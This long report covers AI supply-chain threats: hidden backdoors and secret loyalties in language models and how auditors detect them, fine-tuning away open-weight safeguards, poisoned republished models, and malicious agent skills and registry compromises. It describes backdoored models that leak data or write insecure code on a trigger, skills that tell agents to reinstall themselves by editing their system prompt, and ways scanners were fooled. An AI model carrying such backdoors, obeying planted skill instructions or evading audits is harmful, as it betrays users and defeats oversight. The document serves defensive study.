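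The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each dataset on how concerning they were as training data. At the highest share of poison, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. As the share decreased, this fell to 3 of 5 and then 1 of 3. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. That is useful because one conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence should be enough to start an investigation.

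However, this poison was easy to recognise. The monitor would have much less evidence if the attacker used examples like those of Draganov and colleagues, which passed on a preference through harmless-looking answers. Monitoring also requires access to the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. The conference version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that defenders will probably need both data monitoring and white-box audits, which examine a model's weights and internal activity.

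### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A team at Microsoft has built a white-box scanner for backdoors that needs only a model's files, without the training data or any knowledge of the trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner works because language models memorise parts of their training data. The team found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily, often with the trigger included.

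The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there, using 510 settings for how the model picks words. Much of the output resembles training data. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. A candidate x gets the score

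L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A measures attention, meaning how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate as the model processes them. In a backdoored model this is low for the real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the prompt. H measures how varied the model's output is, and a trigger that leads to one fixed response makes it collapse. It includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The real trigger should therefore have a low score overall. In the last step, the scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

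An audit doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. It missed backdoors when the trigger didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the ten best candidates.

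Microsoft presents the scanner as one layer of defence. It can't examine hosted models from outside, and it works best on backdoors with a fixed response. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that finding part of it would no longer help. Lamerton and Roger's refusals did something very similar. Their models also have no trigger phrase for the scanner to recover, because they activate according to the kind of person the user seems to be. In its final step, the scanner used a separate code checker to recognise insecure code, so an auditor looking for a loyalty would first need some way to measure favouritism.

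The scanner also depends on memorisation, and some backdoors leave little of it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of its own backdoored models.

### Looking inside the model

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a method for detecting hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger phrase. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't set off the hidden behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn it. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts to find those where their internal activity differs most. Prompts merely related to the trigger also stand out, so they can give the auditor a clue to what it is.

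The test that comes closest to a secret loyalty used a model that favoured redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers scored how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The method scored about 0.63, compared with 0.31 for a random order. It beat a random order on all eight backdoored models in the study, and an attacker who knew about the method couldn't hide the backdoor from it without weakening the backdoor. But the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, and the method may work much less well for an auditor whose collection has none.

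Other white-box methods detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On models with known backdoors, these probes scored a triggered case higher than an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. They could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but before release they help only if the auditor happens to try an input that activates the backdoor.

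Detecting a trigger is easier than explaining or disabling it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models that switched language when they saw a trigger. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning off many of those features rarely stopped the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify what triggers a known bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

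There is little white-box evidence on detecting loyalty itself. In *LoyalLens*, a small project by a developer called 2vane, a probe perfectly separated loyal models from clean ones, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But the method needed a clean model with almost identical training for comparison, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A probe for one principal also didn't work for another.

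A larger comparison gives less reason to expect that seeing inside a model will be enough. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model with different tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box method in which a second model generated many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. No white-box tool matched it. White-box tools helped somewhat on the easier models and little or not at all on the harder ones.

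These success rates are much higher than Lamerton and Roger's, but the two studies measured different things. Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, and the figures are averages over all 14 behaviours. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers installed the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confession, which is the method an attacker would presumably choose.

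### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties deserve urgent technical work because the usual checks fail against them. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to a loyalty that a company states openly, but not to one they don't know about. Monitoring the model in use may not help either, since an attacker with access to training could also tamper with the monitor.

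The paper's example from a deployed system is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged this and said it was an unintended result of the model having information about who made it. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the paper's sense, because nobody deliberately trained one in. The case still shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its users being told, and that an auditor who sees only the behaviour may be unable to tell whether anyone planned it.

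The damage such a loyalty could do depends on the model's abilities. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents for long stretches and do a growing share of AI companies' own research, so a lack of intelligence or agency no longer offers much protection. Banerjee and Aarne judged in their report that the models of the time lacked the "situational awareness, intelligence, and agency" to scheme for an attacker, but that judgement is now out of date. In a later essay, Banerjee wrote that attackers can already instil a loyalty that works as intended, or nearly can. He was least sure whether a model could keep one hidden. Developers can read much of a model's written reasoning, which nobody can do with a human spy, but this helps only while the model does its important thinking in writing.

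Banerjee nevertheless thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals that a model develops by accident. He gives five reasons:

- Defenders can install loyalties in test models and study the traces, although he considers this a weak advantage.
- Attackers will probably direct AI research agents to do the work, so a company can look for the plot in its own staff's chat logs.
- One principal is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another.
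- Exposing one plot can put that attacker out of action, though this works less well against a state.
- The list of plausible principals is short. Banerjee puts it at about 25 high-priority names, or up to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training.

The argument about chat logs seems the weakest, since it fails if the attacker runs the training without an AI agent or controls the logs. Executives, whom Banerjee considers among the most likely culprits, may be able to do both. Using one company's model to check another's requires a rival with a comparable model, and he thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest.

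Experiments give some support to working from a short list of principals, because Lamerton and Roger's fixed tests produced no detections until they included the principal's name. Running those tests for 25 names would take only 3,750 answers per model. But the diluted models revealed their loyalty in so few answers that an auditor could easily miss them or mistake a real admission for an invented one. One comparison between principals did work, but it also required the activating situation, and there is no short list of possible situations. If an auditor had 40 situations in mind and ran 20 conversations for each combination of name and situation, 25 names would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search too expensive, though a large AI company could probably afford one that size. With 2,000 names it would take 1.6 million conversations, and the search would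 still fail if the real situation wasn't among the 40.

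## Altering openly released models

To train a secret loyalty into a hosted model, an attacker needs a job at the provider or a way into its systems. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train one into their own copy. Some people will alter a private copy to get help with fraud, hacking or weapons, which affects only that copy but endangers whoever they target. Others may republish an altered copy as a useful version of a well-known model. This endangers everyone who downloads and uses it, and the change may carry over to every model they build from it.

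### What retraining changes and what it costs

Retraining adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model becomes more likely to give the answers in a new set of examples. Because the model can already use language, write programs and do much else, the examples only have to cover what its owner wants to change.

Refusals, which a model learns in post-training, are especially easy to train away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. A little further training on a relevant task can restore the hidden ability.

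Newer models have the same weakness. Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, could defeat the safeguards of all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested, which were among the most popular available, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The researchers worry about disinformation campaigns and email scams. The owner of a private copy can do a lot of damage this way by running it on many machines at once.

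Altering a small model can cost less than $100, but the largest open-weight models require much more equipment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 3,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. Just holding them in memory would take more than 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent that many chips, but few people have that many at home.

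The company that released the model can't undo any of this, since someone misusing the old version has no reason to switch to a corrected one. A provider can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts when it hosts a model, but not when the model runs on someone else's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that the growing hacking skills of open models are "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

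### Republishing an altered copy

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, showed how cheaply someone could prepare a harmful copy of an open-weight model. According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), she first trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept to the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. The flaw kept appearing in answers to new requests, even on unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones, which matches most earlier tests of poisoned fine-tuning.

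Paxton-Fear used ten examples, far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but she controlled the whole training set, while they had to plant theirs among billions of words of ordinary text. Her model also had less to learn than one with a true backdoor. Antipov mentions no trigger, and a model that writes the same flaw for everyone doesn't have to learn when to leave it out. Such a model is also easier to catch, because a user who runs an ordinary security check on the code has a fair chance of finding the flaw.

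Other security researchers have hidden the behaviour better:

- Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes putting a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. The models inserted malicious code only when working on particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally.
- The security company ProjectDiscovery altered a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50, according to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. Inside a coding agent, it worked normally until it saw a trigger phrase, and then it stole login details.
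- David Kaplan of the company Origin made a model that leaked data when it worked on drug development, Antipov reports. It sent the information out through its email tool without telling the user.
- Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by changing a handful of dormant neurons, the small computing units inside a model, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*.

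In Kaplan's example, the harmful instruction doesn't come from a website or document, so a filter that looks for prompt injections won't detect it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues add in *Trained to betray* (2026) that an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset instead of a poisoned model. Developers who fine-tune a model on that dataset then create the harmful version themselves.

These demonstrations show that altering a model takes few resources, but an attacker also has to persuade people to choose the altered copy over the original. The attacker might do this by offering something the original lacks. For instance, many people want "abliterated" models, which are versions modified to stop refusing requests. People who download one already expect its weights to differ from the original's, so a mismatch wouldn't alarm them.

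It is hard to say how often anyone has actually done this. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over a million models, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). Many are altered versions of other models, mostly made for legitimate purposes such as adding a language or a speciality. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models there, or no more than one in 2,500. But JFrog counted harmful programs packed into the model files, which a scanner can recognise, and a model with altered weights may contain no such program.

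Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published six days before the first reports of Paxton-Fear's experiment, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Pliny the Liberator's unproven claim about DeepSeek R1. Semgrep also says nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

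A hostile copy can also affect people who never download it, because developers build new models from existing ones. Further training may weaken a backdoor, as it did in Souly and colleagues' German experiment, or leave it largely intact, as in *Sleeper Agents*. It can also activate one. Researchers have built models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data of their own, and then push advertisements, refuse ordinary requests or become easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. Testing only the downloaded model would not reveal these behaviours.

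### Training a model to resist retraining

One defence against private misuse aims to make safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves less. They used TAR both to restrict knowledge about weapons and to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests, and called it the first method to withstand the tough attacks they tried.

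According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, and that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. One likely reason for the weak resistance is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, while a real attacker can keep trying different settings until one works. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because it needs a lot of computing power and is delicate to run. They note that attackers can consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

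For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject. This worked about as well as their own method before any retraining, but quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous subject. A business that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

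### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues' own method keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that retraining has nothing to uncover. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. A simple program first flagged every document that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

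The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but relevant to weapons. A model can score 46% on these without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they matched an unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

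The researchers then attacked the models by training them on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. None of the earlier studies they compared had used as much retraining, but it took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that is about $100, roughly what Paxton-Fear spent, and a government could afford thousands of times as much.

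Filtering a model's training data probably hinders attackers mainly by making them find the right data to replace it. An attacker can remove a model's refusals by training it on examples of compliance, which are easy to write. Restoring expertise that was filtered out requires collecting a large body of specialist text and knowing what belongs in it. That should stop many amateurs, but not a well-staffed state programme.

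Filtering doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. An agent that can search the web could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the text directly, so the model may add little. This argument is less convincing for the most capable models of late 2026, which can combine and apply what they find much better than the small models in the study.

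Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied text, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained them and supplied the text. The team also trained models on false information about biological threats, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote by altering real papers. This worked no better than filtering alone, and in many cases it raised the models' scores.

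These experiments are the strongest evidence for any defence against retraining, but they only measure answers to factual questions. The models weren't trained as chatbots or agents, and were deliberately less capable than the best models of their size. If the developer of a leading model discarded a twelfth of its training data, the model might lose more useful knowledge of biology than these tests could detect.

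### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But the model was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3, the predecessor Moonshot had already released, which scored 33%. The filtering took away about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

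The predecessor, Kimi K3, was already of some use to attackers. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST, had it attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Moonshot's result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because the two filtered different stages of training. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. The filter therefore probably removed material only from the later stage, after the base model had been trained on a great deal of text about computer security. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than virology is. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw understands much of what it takes to exploit one, and Moonshot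 was trying to make the model better at programming. Its result can't show which of these reasons matters more.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may have been weak at hacking for such a capable model because of its training data. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, which would contain little about advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks questions on it. If so, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident, and Moonshot's further training then made up most of the shortfall. Someone else with the weights and enough computing power might be able to restore the 9.5 points that Moonshot deliberately removed in the same way.

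### Protecting the user of a republished copy

Filtering training data and tamper-resistant training are meant to protect the public from a model's owner, and do little to protect users from copies that an attacker has altered. Even if virology was filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker can still retrain the model to write insecure code, because the attacker supplies the examples. Making a model resistant to every kind of retraining would prevent this, but it would also stop people from adapting the model to their own needs, which is one of the main reasons they use open weights.

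Semgrep argues that the underlying problem is that nobody can inspect a model's weights as they would an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that this is the wrong problem to worry about, and that users need a trustworthy record of where a model came from, training that others can repeat, and a way to tell if anyone has changed the file. Both want better records and independent checks.

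Flyingpenguin's answer works well for someone who wants the original model. If its developer has signed the file, the user can confirm that the copy is unaltered without understanding the weights. But many people want a version someone else has adapted. A signature on that version identifies who made it, and the user still has to decide whether to trust them. Semgrep's point still applies to those users, and their most practical protection may be to restrict what the model can do. Kaplan's altered model could leak data only because it had an email tool.

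## Attacks through model repositories, add-ons and updates

An attacker who has altered a model still has to get it onto other people's machines. Many attackers instead tamper with the software around the model, which requires no model training and can give them the same access to a user's files and accounts. Both methods depend on the public sites and update systems that people use to share AI software.

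### From publisher to running system

Developers usually keep a program's source files in a shared repository, often on GitHub, where other people can propose changes. A series of automated steps, called a release workflow, turns those files into a package and uploads it to a registry, a public site that others download from. PyPI is the main registry for Python software, Hugging Face is the best-known one for models, and ClawHub and skills.sh list skills for agents. The user's installer downloads the package and any others it depends on. Once installed, the program may update itself or read further instructions from the web.

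An attacker can swap or add a file at each of these points:

- in the source repository, by getting a harmful change accepted
- at release, by stealing the credentials used to upload packages
- in the registry, by publishing an impostor under a similar name or breaking into the registry itself
- during installation, by making the package fetch something harmful from elsewhere
- after installation, through an update or a web page that the program reads

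### A test skill that passed every scanner

In June 2026, the security company AIR used several of these openings in one experiment, which The Hacker News (2026) describes. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage for building web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR then proposed adding it to a repository of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared with the whole repository's stars. AIR also paid for an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

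The skill contained an instruction to install a "Stitch SDK" by following the steps on an outside web page. AIR owned the page's address, which at first led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and Nvidia, and those built into skills.sh, rated the skill safe because they examined only the files in the package, which were harmless.

Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page at the address with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. A criminal could have used a similar script to read files or move data, limited only by each agent's permissions.

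AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on company accounts. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR had a reason to make public skill marketplaces look dangerous because it was about to launch its own managed one. The method would be just as worrying if the true figure were a tenth of that.

### Why a single scan isn't enough

A scanner checks a package as it is on the day of the scan, but the agent's later behaviour also depends on what the linked page contains when the agent reads it. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A more thorough scanner would have had the same problem, because the linked page was also harmless when AIR submitted the skill. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason.

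Scanners also miss harmful material that is already in the package. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. They wrote three of their four skills in under an hour. In one, they put 100,000 blank lines before the malicious code, and ClawHub's own scanner cut the file off before reaching it. Another included a compiled program that did something different from the source code beside it.

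The fourth skill took a few hours to make. It redirected the user's software downloads to a site the attacker controlled, and described this as ordinary company policy. Cisco's scanner, which used a language model to judge the skill, reported three low-severity findings and rated it safe. The researchers had to try several wordings before one worked, but they could run the scanner as often as they liked. An attacker can do the same with any scanner open to the public.

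Stricter scanners would also block legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads outside code into another program, which would look very suspicious in a skill from an unknown author. The script has a legitimate purpose, but a scanner has little evidence of that except the author's explanation. Scanners also disagree. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research on seven major scanners in which all seven flagged fewer than one in 500 of the skills that at least one of them flagged.

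Running a skill in a sealed test environment can reveal more than reading it. The security company Zenity gives an agent access to fake passwords and files, has it run the skill, and records what it does. This would catch a skill that downloads malware during the test. But if Zenity had tested AIR's skill before the swap, the agent would have followed Google's real instructions. Testers need to repeat the test for as long as people use the skill, and even then the attacker's page could show them a harmless version.

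### Harmful versions of genuine software

LiteLLM is a gateway library that passes requests to many different AI providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions of it to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner used in the project's release process. Trivy had already been compromised, possibly by the same attacker, and was apparently used to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The attacker could then upload packages directly to PyPI, so the source code on GitHub showed no sign of tampering.

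Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. One ran its code during installation. The other ran its code when an organisation started the gateway, so it could also have changed the answers users received, although the known versions only stole secrets.

The published accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, a company that helped expose the attack, reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, so it should be best placed to know, but its report doesn't explain the difference. The download figures don't measure how many people or companies downloaded the package, because automated systems often download the same package many times a day.

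The altered versions spread so fast because many installers take the newest version by default. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations worked this way. Some users had not chosen LiteLLM but had it because other software depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted an altered version. Organisations using LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of software, were unaffected because its makers had fixed the exact version of each component.

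PyPI blocked the package after 13 users reported it. According to FutureSearch, a mistake in the malicious code caused it to keep starting new copies of itself, which made the attack visible. Without that error, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

The stolen credentials still worked after the packages were removed, and would until their owners replaced them. Some also let the thief publish other software, so the attackers could use secrets stolen from one project's users to tamper with the next project. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign from Trivy through several other victims to LiteLLM and, three days later, to telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI blocked the altered telnyx versions after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

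In July 2025, someone added an instruction to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. The instruction, written in ordinary English, told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the intruder got in through an access token that had more permissions than it needed. Amazon then shipped the change to its customers in an official release. People had installed the extension close to a million times, but Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the added code from running. Amazon replaced the release with a clean one about a week later.

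The Amazon Q case is closer to reprogramming an AI system than the LiteLLM case, because the attacker relied on the assistant to do the damage. It also shows that an official release is weak evidence that software has not been tampered with, since customers who downloaded the extension from the official source and installed every update promptly got the altered version.

### Impostors

Many attackers publish imitations of trusted projects instead of breaking into the real ones. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May, a convincing fake was on Hugging Face. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the site's trending list in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer found it, and Hugging Face took it down.

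The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. They hadn't needed to alter a model's weights, because a small loader program supplied alongside installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. According to Glitchwire, HiddenLayer suspected that bots had inflated the download count, so the number of victims may be far below 244,000. An inflated count would still have helped the attackers, because it put the fake at the top of a list that people use to find popular models.

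Skill marketplaces have had the same problem on a larger scale. Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it calls ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and automatic updaters, and some had names that misspelled "ClawHub". Each listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

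By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 8%. Snyk confirmed malicious instructions in 76 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 2%, while Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of 17%. The true share is uncertain because the companies looked at different times and probably used different definitions.

Little is known about how many people ClawHavoc reached. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of skills from one of the accounts involved. Koi gave ClawHub a full list of the skills it had found so that the marketplace could remove them. But *Technical Report* (2026), a May study of thousands of skills, notes that some malicious skills from a campaign exposed in February were still available.

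The ClawHavoc skills were harmful from the start. In July 2026, another attacker, seeking profit, used the method AIR had tested and let skills become popular before making them harmful. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker copied the whole source repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name on 2 July. The copied skills were the same as the originals when skills.sh first listed them on 5 July.

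On 11 July, the attacker added a harmful installation guide. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and directed the agent to the guide only if it had to install Paperclip. The guide's instructions were to download and run a program that searched more than 100 places for passwords and access keys. The guide also described the attacker's version as the only supported one, which steered agents away from the real Paperclip.

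The marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installations by the beginning of August. That total covers several related skills and may count the same user many times. It also includes installations from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. The owners of skills.sh and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report, 22 days after the skills became harmful.

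The same attacker also put two packages on PyPI that month. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new packages, and reports from trusted researchers can block a package automatically. The skill marketplace had scanners too, but nobody reported the attacker's skills for three weeks while they appeared on its trending list. How quickly somebody notices an attack seems to depend a great deal on whether people are already watching the registry.

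Some skills are made to stay on the machine. Zenity (2026) found one that instructed the agent to change its system prompt so it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another removed Claude's tool for creating skills and took its place without notifying the user. A third had more than 250,000 installations and went undetected for several months. Zenity announced these findings together with its scanning service, so it too gains from public alarm. But it gives enough technical detail about the Paperclip campaign for others to check.

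### Breaking into the registry itself

An attacker who controlled a registry could replace the genuine files without needing a convincing fake. This makes an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 especially worrying. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that autonomous AI agents got into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site.

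Hugging Face also checked the software it publishes and found that no unauthorised code change, package or container image had gone out, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It saw no database changes made from the machines it examined. Dubach points out that the intruders may still have had write access, meaning the ability to change files, and not used it. The findings are good news for people who downloaded models that month, but they are weaker evidence of what a different intruder could have done with the same credentials.

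An attacker with write access to Hugging Face's public files could reach more users than any of the impostors did. Users couldn't rely on the site's records to detect a swap, because an intruder who replaced a model might also replace the fingerprint displayed next to it. They would need evidence from the model's publisher that someone controlling the site couldn't forge.

### What signing and provenance records can stop

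A digital signature provides such evidence. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher computes the file's hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which nobody else has.
3. The user's software computes the hash of the file it received.
4. It uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash, and rejects the file if it doesn't.

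The user has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. LiteLLM, which began signing its container images after the attack, recommends taking the key from one fixed version of its source code. That version's identifier is a hash, so nobody can change the key without changing the identifier.

A signature shows who released a file, but not how they made it. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source repository a package came from and which release workflow built it. PyPI supports these records through Trusted Publishers. A project first tells PyPI which workflow may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, its host, such as GitHub, confirms its identity, and PyPI accepts an upload made with a credential that soon expires. The project no longer needs a long-lasting upload credential that someone could steal and use months later. Users can also see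 when a release didn't come through the normal workflow.

These checks would have made a difference in some of the cases and not in others.

| Case | How the attacker got in | How long it lasted | Would signing or provenance have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Uploaded packages with stolen credentials | 40 minutes to 2.5 hours | Probably |
| Amazon Q | Added an instruction to an official release | About a week | No |
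| False OpenAI repository | Copied a real model's page | About 18 hours | Only for users who insisted on OpenAI's signature |
| ClawHavoc | Published new malicious skills | Months, for some skills | No |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | Copied real skills, then altered them | 22 days | Only for users who checked the publisher |
| AIR's test | Changed a web page outside the package | Not a real attack | No |

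FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, because the attacker would have had to take over the release workflow instead of just stealing a credential. That is probably true of the attack as it happened, but the compromised scanner was running inside the project's release process, so a determined attacker might have published through the approved workflow. PyPI recommends having a person approve each release, which would make this harder.

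In the Amazon Q case, Amazon released the altered version, so any signature on it would have been genuine. In AIR's test, a signature on the skill would have covered the address of the outside page but not the page's contents. The skill's author could have included a hash of the page, which would have let the agent refuse the page if it changed. An attacker who writes the skill has no reason to include a hash, so the marketplace would have to require one.

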